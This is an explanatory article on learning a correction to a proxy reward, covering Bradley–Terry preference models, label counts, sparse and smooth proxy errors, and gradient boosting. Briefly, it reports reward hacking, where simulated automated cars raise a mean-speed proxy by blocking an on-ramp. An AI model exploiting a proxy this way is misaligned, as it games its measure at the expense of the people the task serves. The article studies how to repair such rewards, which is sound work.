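# When a learned correction to a proxy reward needs fewer labels than learning the full reward

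## What does it mean to correct a proxy reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving each of its outcomes a number, the reward, and adjusting the system to produce outcomes with higher numbers. People can often recognise a good outcome but not write down a formula for it, so developers work with two quantities. The true reward is the score that reflects what the people concerned want. It has no formula, so the only way to learn its value for a given case is to ask somebody, and each human or expert judgement obtained this way is called a label. The proxy reward is a score that is easy to obtain for every case but only partly agrees with the true reward.

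Automatic grading of written work is an everyday example. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI asked professionals to make blind comparisons of work on the same task. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained an automatic grader to make them. The grader matched the experts' choice 66% of the time, and the experts matched each other 71% of the time. Here the experts' view of quality is the true reward, each expert comparison is a label, and the grader is the proxy. OpenAI still recommends using experts and does not treat the grader as a full substitute. The two percentages look close, but they are averages, so the grader could still be badly wrong about one kind of work, such as spreadsheets.

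Someone who owns such a grader and can pay for a few hundred more expert judgements could use them to build a new grader from scratch, or to find where the existing one is wrong and adjust its scores there. Correcting a proxy means doing the latter.

### The reward as proxy plus error

Write $r(x)$ for the true reward of a case $x$, $p(x)$ for the proxy reward, and $g(x)$ for the difference between them. Then

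$$r(x) = p(x) + g(x), \qquad g(x) = r(x) - p(x).$$

The function $g$ is the error of the proxy, also called the residual. A correction is a function learned from labels and combined with the proxy to approximate $r$. The simplest correction is an estimate of $g$ that is added to the proxy, but a correction can also multiply the proxy or apply only to some inputs.

For a car that has to drive round obstacles to a goal, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot training, suggests a proxy that anyone could write down from the task description: minus 1 near an obstacle, plus 10 near the goal, and 0 elsewhere. This proxy doesn't account for safe speed or for how much speed the car loses along its path. Those preferences are hard to specify by hand, so the learned part, $g$, has to supply them.

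Any reward can be split like this, whatever the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write the true reward as proxy plus correction "without loss of generality". If the proxy $p$ is zero everywhere, the correction $g$ is simply the true reward $r$, and if $p$ is random, $g$ is $r$ minus those random values. Since the split holds even for a useless proxy, it does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed.

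In a small example, fifty answers each have one true mark, and experts mark each answer twice. Someone who learns from scratch, without using the proxy, averages the two expert marks for each answer. Someone who corrects the grader subtracts the grader's mark from that average to estimate $g$ for the answer, then adds the grader's mark back. Both end up with the same fifty numbers because the grader's marks cancel out.

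Learning the correction takes fewer labels only if the proxy has some further property, such as an error that is simpler than the reward. If the grader's only fault is that it over-marks long answers, two numbers describe $g$ (one for long answers and one for short), while $r$ still takes fifty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that data-efficiency may increase if the correction lies in a lower-dimensional space than the full reward. Their "may" is appropriate for now, because why errors should often be simple is a separate question.

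The error may also be smaller than the reward without being any simpler. If the grader is never off by more than three points, the guess that $g$ is zero is already within three points everywhere, and a fitting method that penalises large corrections starts from that guess. Cao and colleagues derive a penalty on the square of the correction by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the proxy. In their code, they replaced this penalty with a hard limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1.

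Finally, the proxy may help to choose which cases to label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a system on the current corrected proxy, then ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference system built from rules of thumb or earlier use. They expect the contrast to expose behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. This way of reducing labels does not strictly depend on splitting $r$ into the proxy and a correction, since one could use the proxy to choose cases and still learn the whole of $r$ from them.

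### Four things to do with a proxy

The simplest option is to ignore the proxy and learn the reward from scratch. This is the standard procedure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns a reward model entirely from people's preferences. The learned model cannot inherit the proxy's faults, but it also needs labels to relearn everything the proxy already had right.

Using the proxy alone requires no labels, but training searches for outcomes with a high proxy reward, and some of these are bad. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the proxy for good traffic flow is mean vehicle speed, and automated cars can raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody else joins the highway. In two simulated robot tasks, Cao and colleagues found that training on the proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while training on the same proxies with a learned correction succeeded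 100% of the time.

A third use is to fine-tune the proxy by training it further on labels. This works only if the proxy is itself a trainable model, and nothing in the further training makes the model keep what the proxy had right. Cao and colleagues compared this with learning a correction on a task where a simulated robot arm must press a button. They first learned a reward from demonstrations. Fine-tuning that reward with preferences stalled at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and adding a learned correction reached 100%. They attributed the failure to the sudden change of training objective and to differences between the demonstrations and the situations the robot later met. This is only one task, so it does not show that fine-tuning fails in general.

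The remaining use is to freeze the proxy and learn only $g$. The proxy can then be anything that returns a number, such as a distance formula or a piece of code, because nobody needs to adjust its insides. Some systems mix these uses. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, add a learned residual to a reward written in code, but they also have a language model revise the code as preferences come in, so their proxy moves while the correction is being fitted. (A model that interprets images and video supplies their preference labels, not people.)

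### Scores and comparisons

Labels come in two forms. A score label is a number for one outcome, such as 70 out of 100. Subtracting the proxy's score from the expert's gives a direct but noisy estimate of $g$. The subtraction makes sense only if the expert and the proxy use the same scale. But according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the scale can vary substantially between raters, even after careful training, and from day to day for the same rater.

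A comparison label records only which of two outcomes is better, but people seem to give comparisons more reliably than scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, 100 per task, and randomly assigned each worker to either score or compare. They then converted the scores into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. When workers judged which of two circles fills more of its box, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of those derived from scores. For distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. The gap was much narrower for rating advertising taglines (29% and 31%), the task most like judging quality. Taglines had no right answer, so error in that task meant only disagreement between workers.

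### Where the proxy enters a comparison

A comparison label does not give a reading of $g$ that one could obtain by subtraction, so it needs a model that links preferences to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the true rewards of two outcomes. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers outcome 1 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

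The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of preferring outcome 1 divided by the probability of preferring outcome 2, are then just $r_1 - r_2$. Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a lead of one unit gives outcome 1 a 73% chance. Putting $p + g$ in place of $r$ yields

$$\log \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = (p_1 - p_2) + (g_1 - g_2).$$

Statisticians call the first bracket an offset, which R Documentation's *Include an Offset in a Model Formula* defines as a term with a known coefficient of 1 rather than an estimated one. By contrast, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) adds a home advantage to the log-odds of baseball results and estimates its size from the games (it multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35). A frozen proxy needs no such estimate because $p_1 - p_2$ can be computed before any labels are collected, so the labels are needed only to estimate $g_1 - g_2$.

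Suppose the grader scores answer 1 three units above answer 2. Before any correction is learned, the model gives a probability of about 0.95 that the expert will choose answer 1. The label's gradient on $g_1 - g_2$ has size one minus the probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice. If the expert chooses answer 1, the gradient is about 0.05, so the label hardly changes the correction. If the expert chooses answer 2, the gradient is about 0.95 in the opposite direction. Without a proxy, any first label would have a gradient of size 0.5, whichever answer the expert chose.

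Any amount that both outcomes' scores share cancels in a comparison, so adding ten to both $p_1$ and $p_2$ leaves their difference unchanged. *OR Else* (2026) makes the same point about reward models for language models, where training depends only on differences between scores and the zero of the scale therefore has no meaning. A grader that scores everything ten points too high has no error that comparisons can detect, but learning from score labels requires estimating those ten points. In robot training, the two stretches of behaviour being compared must have the same length, because otherwise a constant added at every time step adds up to different totals.

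The proxy's scale affects the correction that must be learned. Doubling every proxy score doubles the offset, so the model predicts more certainty from the judges. A proxy equal to $r/2$ ranks every case correctly, but it leaves a correction of $g = r/2$, which is as complicated as the reward. The correction used by Cao and colleagues stays between −1 and 1, so it could never overturn a proxy whose scores spread much more widely, and they shrink any such proxy before use.

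### How many labels it takes

Label noise is the random part of a label, which can make two people, or one person a week apart, judge the same case differently. Its size varies widely with the subject. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marked the same exam answers with an intraclass correlation of 0.949, where 1 means that all the variation in marks comes from the answers and none from the markers. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in German tax law reached 0.367 on 20 statements and agreed fully on only three. If all of that disagreement were random noise, reaching the same relative accuracy would take about thirty times as many labels in the tax case. Some of it probably comes from real differences in standards, which more labels from the same people would not average out. Correcting a proxy doesn't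 reduce the noise either, because subtracting $p$ from an expert's score leaves the random part unchanged.

A method's sample complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a stated accuracy. For score labels, Shah and colleagues show that the best achievable average squared error is exactly $d\sigma^2/n$, with $d$ unknown marks, $n$ labels spread evenly over them and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon$ thus takes $n = d\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ labels, so halving the number of unknowns halves the number of labels needed. For comparisons, they prove upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on $d$ and $n$, so which kind of label is more efficient depends largely on how noisy each kind is.

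The function class, the set of functions that a learning method can choose from, determines the number of unknowns. A class that applies one correction to all answers has one unknown, while a large neural network can represent a very wide range of functions. More labels don't help if the class is too small to contain a function close to the true error. With few labels, a method choosing from too large a class fits the noise, even though the class contains a good function.

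Both failures occur in the example of the fifty answers. Suppose the grader over-marks the 25 long answers by 8 points and marks the 25 short ones correctly. Expert marks scatter around the true mark with a standard deviation of 10, and there are 100 labels, two for each answer. The squared error is the misfit of the class plus the noise term, $d\sigma^2/n$, where $d$ is now the number of values to fit.

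| Use of the 100 labels | Numbers to fit | Misfit (squared) | Noise (squared) | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: grader alone | 0 | 32 | 0 | 5.7 |
| One correction for all answers | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4.1 |
| One for long answers, one for short | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| One for each answer, the same as learning from scratch | 50 | 0 | 50 | 7.1 |

With 100 labels, learning from scratch does worse than using the faulty grader uncorrected. It would need 2,500 labels to match the two-number correction. But that correction works because someone guessed that length was the problem. If they had split the answers by a topic unrelated to length, the misfit would have stayed at 16 and the typical error at a little over 4 points.

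Ni and colleagues note that in robotics, large nonlinear reward models can express complex goals but often use feedback inefficiently. They attribute this to the labels as well as the models, because a preference between two whole stretches of behaviour does not show which moment led to it. More labels favour the more flexible model. With 10,000 labels in the example above, fitting all fifty numbers reduces the typical error to 0.7 points, while the correction by topic is still off by 4 points.

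## Why might the proxy's error be easier to learn than the reward?

A proxy's error is not always easier to learn than the reward. In *Predicting with Proxies*, a study of proxies in online commerce and medicine, Bastani (2018) warns that with few labels, estimating the error can be harder than learning the true model.

The error can be easier to learn than the reward because the proxy has only a few wrong parameters, because the error varies more smoothly from case to case than the reward does, or because the error is small. None of these implies the others. For example, a grader that gives twenty points too many for good spelling and is otherwise right has only one wrong parameter, but its error is large. If a grader is instead off by a point or two with no discernible pattern, its error is small but very irregular.

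### Few wrong weights

Suppose the true reward of an answer is a weighted sum of 200 features, such as its length, its spelling mistakes and the number of sources it cites:

$$r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_{200}\, x_{200}.$$

All 200 weights matter. If the features are uncorrelated and standardised to have variance 1, the squared error of the predictions is the sum of the squared errors of the weights. With $n$ score labels of noise variance 1, that sum is about $200/n$, the same formula as for the fifty exam marks, with weights in place of marks. Reaching a squared error of 0.05 therefore takes about 4,000 labels.

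Suppose a developer has a proxy that uses the same features and gets 195 of the weights right. The difference between each label and the proxy's score then depends on only five features. If the developer knows which five, the squared error is about $5/n$, and 100 labels are enough.

Usually nobody knows which five. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five features out of 200, but the cost of searching among them grows only with the logarithm of that number. The usual expression for the squared error is of the order of

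$$\frac{s \ln(d/s)}{n} = \frac{5 \ln 40}{n} \approx \frac{18.4}{n},$$

with $d$ features and $s$ wrong weights. This gives about 370 labels, before constants.

With $n$ labels, the estimate of each weight's error has random noise of standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of 200 such noise terms is typically around $\sqrt{2 \ln 200} \approx 3.3$ times that, so a method has to ignore any apparent error below this threshold, or it will "correct" weights that were right. The simplest such method sets estimated errors below the threshold to zero and shrinks the rest toward zero by the threshold. If the five wrong weights are far off, the method's squared error is about $5(1 + 2\ln 200)/n$, or $58/n$, so it needs about 1,160 labels to reach a squared error of 0.05. With this method, the proxy therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of three or four, not the factor of eleven that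 the formula without constants suggests.

The same method would not work on the reward itself. It relies on most of the unknowns being zero, and all 200 of the reward's weights are non-zero.

### Bastani's two-step estimator

In Bastani's setting, the proxy is a prediction task with plentiful data. A travel website, for example, has far more data on which hotels people click on than on which ones they book. She assumes that both outcomes are weighted sums of the same features plus noise, and that the true weights equal the proxy's weights plus a vector $\delta$ in which only $s$ of the $d$ entries are non-zero.

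The first step fits the proxy weights $\hat\beta^{\,proxy}$ to the proxy data by ordinary least squares. The second step uses the $n$ labels of the true outcome, $y_i$, and chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i \cdot \beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left|\beta_j - \hat\beta_j^{\,proxy}\right|.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the labels, and the second penalises every departure from the proxy. A $\lambda$ close to zero gives the model that labels alone would give, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the proxy.

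The penalty uses absolute values because this keeps most weights exactly at the proxy's values. For example, suppose the features are uncorrelated and standardised, and $\lambda = 0.4$. If a weight estimated from the labels alone differs from the proxy's value by 0.15, the estimator keeps the proxy's value. If it differs by 1, the estimator moves the weight by 0.8. A penalty on squares, like the one Cao and colleagues derived for robot rewards, would shrink all the differences in the same proportion, adding a little noise to every weight that the proxy already had right.

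Bastani's guarantee assumes that the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than some constant, and that the proxy data is rich enough to determine every proxy weight. It also assumes what statisticians call the compatibility condition, which here means that the features whose weights are wrong can't be closely predicted from the other features in the labelled data. This fails, for example, if a grader over-rewards length, and length rises and falls almost exactly with the number of paragraphs. The labels then aren't enough to tell which of the two weights to change.

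Under these assumptions Bastani proves an upper limit on the sum of the absolute errors of all the weights. For uncorrelated features and any $\lambda$, the sum is at most

$$\tfrac{5}{4}\,(5 + 2s)\,\lambda,$$

except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the numbers of labels and proxy observations grow. Correlations between the features raise the limit. To reach a total absolute error of $\xi$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimator needs a number of labels of the order of

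$$\frac{s^2\sigma^2 \log^2(d\sigma/\xi)}{\xi^2}, \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{d^2\sigma^2}{\xi^2}$$

for learning from scratch. The counts involve $s^2$ and $d^2$ because the theorem adds up absolute errors. Bastani also proves a version for squared errors, which grows with $s$ as in the 200-feature example.

The second step is more complicated because the proxy weights are also estimated from data, so each is slightly off. The labels then have to correct a few large errors plus a little noise in every weight. Much of the proof shows that the method tolerates this noise, given enough proxy data. The problem doesn't arise if the proxy is a fixed formula or a piece of code, which doesn't have to be estimated.

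The theorem shows how the number of labels grows, but it is too loose to determine whether a correction needs fewer labels than learning from scratch in a particular case. With 200 uncorrelated features, five wrong weights, noise variance 1 and unlimited proxy data, it guarantees a total absolute error below 1 with 95% probability only when there are at least about 630,000 labels. Learning from scratch reaches that error on average with about 25,000. The guarantee starts to beat learning from scratch at roughly 1,100 features. The method does much better in simulations, so the weakness is in the proof.

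Bastani also studies two common ways to combine proxy data with labeled data. One averages the proxy model with a model fitted to the labels, and the other trains a single model on all the data with more weight on the labels. She proves that neither can beat the better of the proxy-only and label-only models by more than a constant factor, even with the best possible mixing weight. This is because the same weight applies to every feature, so neither method can rely mainly on the proxy for 195 features and on the labels for the other five.

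In her simulation there were 100 features, 1,000 proxy observations and 150 labels. When about ten of the proxy's weights were off by 0.1, the two-step estimator performed almost as well as an oracle given the error in advance. When all the weights were off, it did only slightly better than weighted training.

### Two cases with real data

The first case uses 2.2 million hotel listings that the travel website Expedia showed customers. Clicks were the proxy and bookings the true outcome. The dataset was large enough to fit accurate models of both and compare their weights on 15 features. The weights were nearly the same except for price, which discouraged booking much more than clicking. This is direct evidence that an error can be sparse, but getting it required enough bookings to fit an accurate model without the proxy.

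Bastani then made labels scarce by drawing 100 random samples of 10,000 listings and keeping half of each for testing. The two-step estimator closed half the gap between its best competitor, weighted training, and a model trained on the full data. It identified price as a source of error in about 70% of the runs.

The second case is a harder test, predicting diabetes at a medium-sized healthcare provider from about 100 features. The provider had records of 301 patients, and two larger providers had records of 980 between them. Setting aside half of the 301 patients for testing left about 150, of whom only around 20 had diabetes. The two-step estimator predicted best by a clear margin.

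The errors it found had plausible causes. The larger providers recorded impaired fasting glucose, a warning sign of diabetes, for 4.6% of their patients, and the medium-sized one for 0.6%. A physician suggested that doctors at the medium-sized provider may not have wanted to make patients fast for the test. The larger providers also recorded obesity more often (5.6% against 0.9%), although patients' body mass index did not differ significantly. Both codes therefore predicted diabetes well at the larger providers and poorly at the medium-sized one, while most other features meant the same thing everywhere.

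These cases support Bastani's explanation that errors are often sparse because a specific mechanism usually causes them and affects only some of the features. However, each case has one fixed number of labels, so neither measures how many labels the proxy saved. Both also depend on features that people had already named and separated. If someone replaced the 200 features in the earlier example with 200 mixtures of them, the proxy would make the same predictions, but nearly all its weights would be wrong. This matters for neural networks, which have no natural list of internal features and where low-dimensional adapters are used for a similar purpose.

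Clicks were also about ten times as common as bookings. Bastani scaled the clicks down by that factor before fitting, because a proxy on the wrong scale can have errors in every weight.

### A smoother function

Many rewards are not weighted sums. If nobody knows the form of the reward, a method can still learn it by assuming that similar cases have similar rewards, and the number of labels then depends on how smooth the reward is. Statisticians measure smoothness with a number $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the function cannot change faster than some fixed slope. At $\beta = 4$, it has three derivatives, and the third cannot change faster than some fixed slope. With $k$ features, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

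$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + k)}.$$

A simple method shows where this comes from. It divides the space of cases into boxes with sides of length $h$ and predicts the average label in each box. For $\beta = 1$, the reward inside a box differs from its average by an amount proportional to $h$, which adds a squared error proportional to $h^2$. There are $1/h^k$ boxes, so each contains about $nh^k$ labels, and the noise in its average adds a squared error of about $1/(nh^k)$. Smaller boxes reduce the first error but increase the second. With eight features, the two balance at $h = n^{-1/10}$, and the total squared error is then proportional to $n^{-1/5}$. Halving it takes $2^5 = 32$ times as many labels.

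For $\beta = 4$, the method can fit a cubic polynomial in each box, which brings the squared misfit down to about $h^8$. The boxes can then be larger, the squared error is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes only four times as many labels. The benefit depends heavily on the number of features:

| Features | Labels needed to halve the squared error, $\beta = 1$ | Labels needed to halve the squared error, $\beta = 4$ |
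|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| 8 | 32 times as many | 4 times as many |
| 20 | 2,048 times as many | 11 times as many |

Smoothness hardly helps when there is one feature, but with eight, cutting the squared error from 0.2 to 0.05 takes 1,024 times as many labels for the rougher function and 16 times as many for the smoother one. These rates don't apply to very small numbers of labels. A cubic in eight variables has 165 coefficients, so smoothness cannot help until there are several hundred labels.

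A proxy helps if it captures the part of the reward that changes sharply. For example, people's opinion of a computer program might drop sharply if the program fails its tests and otherwise vary gradually with how readable it is. A proxy that runs the tests captures the sharp drop, so labels are needed only to learn the gradual effect of readability.

Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, analyse this idea for two related prediction problems, a source with many observations and a target with few. In their example, the source function oscillates increasingly fast towards one end of its range, and the target function is the same curve plus the line $x$. Learning the target directly means learning all the oscillations from a few points. Their method first fits the source, then uses the target labels to learn a correction.

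They prove that the squared error is at most of the order of

$$n_{so}^{-2\alpha_{so}/(2\alpha_{so}+k)} + n_{ta}^{-2\alpha_w/(2\alpha_w+k)},$$

where $n_{so}$ and $n_{ta}$ are the numbers of source and target observations, and $\alpha_{so}$ and $\alpha_w$ are the smoothness of the source function and of the difference. The smoothness of the target itself does not appear, so the scarce labels pay only for the difference. The theorem covers smoothness values only between 0 and 1. Within that range, a target with smoothness 0.5 and eight features would need 512 times as many labels to halve the error, while a difference with smoothness close to 1 would need a little over 32 times as many.

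Their experiments show smaller gains. One used simulated robot-arm data with eight input features and 320 source observations. With 40 target labels, the best version of their method had a mean squared error of 0.052, against 0.063 for kernel ridge regression (a standard flexible method) trained on the target labels alone. Kernel ridge regression needed about 80 labels, or roughly twice as many, to do as well. With 320 labels, it was marginally better (0.040 against 0.041). The source data were fairly linear and the target data were not, so subtracting the source probably left most of the difficult part still to be learned.

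A second experiment used brain scans to predict people's response times in a psychological test, with 80 labels from one person and 300 observations from others. Models trained only on the other people did worse than always guessing the average. Learning from scratch explained 10% of the variance on average, and the best correction explained 12%. The correction mostly made the results more consistent, reducing their standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.06.

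### How close to smooth the error has to be

Real errors are unlikely to be perfectly smooth. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (Cai and Pu, 2024) allows for this by assuming that the difference between the two functions, here the proxy and the reward, is a polynomial plus a remainder whose average absolute size is at most $\varepsilon$. The remainder can be a tall, narrow spike, so the proxy may be badly wrong about a few cases.

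If the proxy is available for free everywhere, their result reduces to a squared error of the order of

$$\frac{1}{n} + \min(\varepsilon, \tau)\cdot\tau, \qquad \tau = n^{-\beta/(2\beta + k)},$$

where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the true function. Learning from scratch gives $\tau^2$. If the error is exactly a polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is zero, the squared error falls like $1/n$, and halving it takes only twice as many labels however many features there are. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\tau$, the proxy does not improve the rate at all. With eight features, $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 labels, $\tau$ is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 from scratch and about 0.026 for a proxy with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

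Unlike Du and colleagues, Cai and Pu also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on their worst-case guarantee by more than logarithmic factors under the same assumptions.

The threshold $\tau$ shrinks as labels accumulate, so any fixed proxy with an irregular remainder eventually stops helping. How soon this happens depends on the number of features. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 8,000 labels for one feature and about ten trillion for eight. Both numbers ignore constants, which can be large. In one of Cai and Pu's simulations, with one feature and 200 labels, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.14, but the advantage had disappeared by the time $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.015, when the proxy was wrong by up to 3 units on only 2% of the range.

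Their estimator guards against such spikes. It uses half of the labels to fit the true function without the proxy and draws a confidence band around the result. It uses the other half to fit a polynomial correction, which it adds to the proxy. Wherever the corrected proxy falls outside the band, the estimator replaces it with the nearest edge of the band. The final error can therefore exceed the error of learning from scratch by at most a constant factor, even if the proxy is terrible somewhere.

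Cai and Pu also find that the proxy can be much rougher than the true function without doing harm, as long as the difference between them is simple.

### A smaller function

The third possibility is that the error is as complicated as the reward but smaller. Take the 200-feature reward again, with no correct weights in the proxy this time. Let $B$ be the norm of the weights to be learned, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. A method that shrinks its fitted weights towards zero accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. With the best amount of shrinkage, its squared error is

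$$\frac{B^2 V}{B^2 + V}, \qquad V = \frac{200}{n}.$$

Since $B^2 + V$ is never less than $2B\sqrt{V}$, this is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}B\sqrt{V}$. Setting that bound equal to a target $\epsilon$ gives

$$n = \frac{200\,B^2}{4\epsilon^2}.$$

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights, and people use them for models that have more parameters than labels. In the leading term, the number of labels grows with the square of the norm. If the weights for the error have one-fifth the norm of the weights for the reward, learning the error therefore takes 25 times fewer labels, according to the bound.

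But the bound is only an upper limit, and the ratio of two upper limits can be very different from the ratio of the quantities they limit. In this example the exact number of labels is also known. Solving the first formula for $n$ gives

$$n = 200\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - \frac{1}{B^2}\right).$$

If the reward has norm 1 and the error has norm 0.2, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Target squared error | Reward, bound | Error, bound | Reward, exact | Error, exact |
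|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 55,600 | 2,200 | 6,500 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 19,800 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 million | 2 million | 199,800 | 195,000 |

The bounds differ by a factor of 25 in every row, but the exact label counts differ by a factor of four at the loosest target and are nearly equal at the strictest. This is because a small proxy error gives a head start worth a fixed number of labels, here 4,800, but does not speed up learning after that. A close proxy is therefore most valuable to someone who needs only moderate accuracy. For a target of 0.05, the uncorrected proxy is good enough, since its squared error is 0.04.

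The exact formula also assumes that the developer knows how much to shrink. In practice, the developer has to use some labels to find this out, usually by holding a few back and testing different amounts of shrinkage on them.

The benefit of a small error also depends on whether its slopes are small or only its values. Suppose the error is a general function of eight features with $\beta = 1$, and its steepest slope is one-fifth of the reward's. Boxes can then be five times as wide for the same misfit, which reduces their number by a factor of $5^8$, or about 390,000, as long as more than one box is still needed. An error with small values but steep slopes does not have this advantage. For example, if a grader is wrong by at most one point but in an unpredictable direction for each answer, the error is small everywhere but still has to be learned answer by answer.

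A constant offset, such as ten extra points for every answer, can also give the error a large norm. Fitting the constant separately, without a penalty, takes one parameter, and the shrinkage then applies only to the small remainder.

### The reward's complexity and the environment's

The calculations so far only cover predicting scores for given cases. In reinforcement learning, the system also has to learn how its environment responds to its actions. If people had to supply more labels for more complicated environments, a simpler correction might do little to reduce the total number of labels.

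Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this need not happen. Their algorithm first explores the environment without any human input, then uses what it has learned to choose pairs of behaviours whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. People compare the two behaviours in each pair only after the pairs are chosen. The algorithm fits the reward to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and looks for the behaviour with the highest fitted reward.

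For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the number of comparisons needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible behaviour is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how large the total reward can get. An earlier algorithm, which asked people for comparisons while it was still exploring, had an additional term, $|S|^2|A|d/\epsilon^2$, with $|S|$ the number of situations and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 20 features, $|S|^2|A|d$ is 200 million, while $d^2$ is 400. The new algorithm still needs as much experience of the environment as the old one, but this experience is usually much cheaper than human judgement.

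The theorem doesn't involve a proxy, but a frozen proxy would enter the Bradley–Terry model as a known offset, so a similar result probably holds with $d$ counting only the features that the correction uses. If the proxy were wrong about five known features out of 20, $d^2$ would fall from 400 to 25. The full version of the bound also grows with the square of the norm of the reward's weights, so a correction with smaller weights should lower it further, with the same reservations about comparing upper bounds. The bound is loose in other ways too, since it grows with at least the fourth power of the number of steps in each behaviour.

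The proxy would not reduce $\kappa$, though. This factor appears because people nearly always give the same answer when one behaviour is much better than the other, so the answer carries little information. The amount of information depends on the gap in true reward, which the proxy does not change. A comparison between two outcomes with equal true rewards gives about five times as much information about the correction as one between outcomes whose true rewards are three units apart. Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by asking people to compare single actions in the same situation, where the gap is usually smaller than between whole stretches of behaviour.

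The number of comparisons needed to learn a reward stays independent of the environment's size only if the reward has a compact description. If every combination of situation and action has its own unrelated reward, then $d = |S||A|$, which is 10,000 in the example above, and the number of comparisons grows with the environment. Even then, a correction can avoid this growth if the proxy already accounts for the case-by-case detail and its error depends on only a few features.

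## What do boosting and delta-learning show?

Boosting and delta-learning are established methods that learn to correct an existing predictor's errors instead of learning the full target. Boosting is a general machine learning technique, and chemists use delta-learning to improve fast, approximate calculations. Delta-learning often reduces the number of labels needed, but boosting does not by itself. Chemists have published prediction errors with and without the approximate calculation, but their labels contain almost no noise.

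### Gradient boosting, step by step

Boosting builds an accurate predictor by adding up many simple ones. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described the version now known as gradient boosting. For score labels and squared error, it works as follows:

1. Predict the same number for every case, namely the average of the labels.
2. Subtract the current prediction from each label to get the residuals.
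3. Fit a simple function to the residuals. This is usually a small decision tree, which sorts the cases into a few groups and predicts the average residual of each group.
4. Add this function to the current prediction and go back to step 2.

The procedure does not readjust earlier functions when it adds a new one.

Suppose an expert has marked four answers, and the simple functions can split them only by length or by whether they cite sources. The average mark is 62. The best first split is by sources, which subtracts 10 points from the answers without sources and adds 10 to the others. A second split, by length, removes the remaining two points of error.

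| Answer | Expert's mark | Residual from the average | Residual after the split by sources | Residual from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no sources | 50 | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| Short, with sources | 70 | +8 | −2 | 0 |
| Long, no sources | 54 | −8 | +2 | −8 |
| Long, with sources | 74 | +12 | +2 | −8 |

The last column starts instead from an automatic grader whose only error is giving long answers eight points too many, so a single split by length completes the fit. Steps 2 to 4 work the same way whatever the first prediction is, and Friedman calls the starting function an "initial guess". Gradient boosting therefore learns an additive correction to a frozen proxy if it starts from that proxy instead of the average.

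This also works for comparisons. When labels are not scores, Friedman replaces the residual with the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss on each label changes as the current prediction changes. For the Bradley–Terry model, this is the gradient from the earlier two-answer example.

### The weak-learning condition

In the late 1980s, computer scientists asked whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing could be made as accurate as desired. They found that it could, under a condition called weak learning. For yes-or-no labels, this condition requires the method to find a rule with an error rate of at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, however the cases are weighted.

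The weighting is what makes the condition demanding. AdaBoost, the best-known early boosting algorithm, gives more weight after each round to the cases that its latest rule got wrong. The next rule then has to beat chance on a set of cases dominated by the earlier mistakes. If every rule manages this by at least $\gamma$, the share of labelled cases that the combined predictor gets wrong after $T$ rounds is at most

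$$(1 - 4\gamma^2)^{T/2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, each rule is right 60% of the time. On 1,000 labelled cases, about 340 rounds bring the error bound below one in a thousand, so the combined predictor makes no mistakes on them.

All 340 rounds use the same 1,000 labels. Friedman's algorithm likewise fits every stage to the same cases. Boosting fits residuals to get a good fit to the labels one already has, so its success is not evidence that residuals take fewer labels to learn.

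For squared error, each new function must correlate with the residuals, which is the counterpart of beating chance. A function with correlation $c$ removes a fraction $c^2$ of the squared residuals. At $c = 0.2$, each stage removes 4% of the remaining squared residuals, so halving them takes 17 stages.

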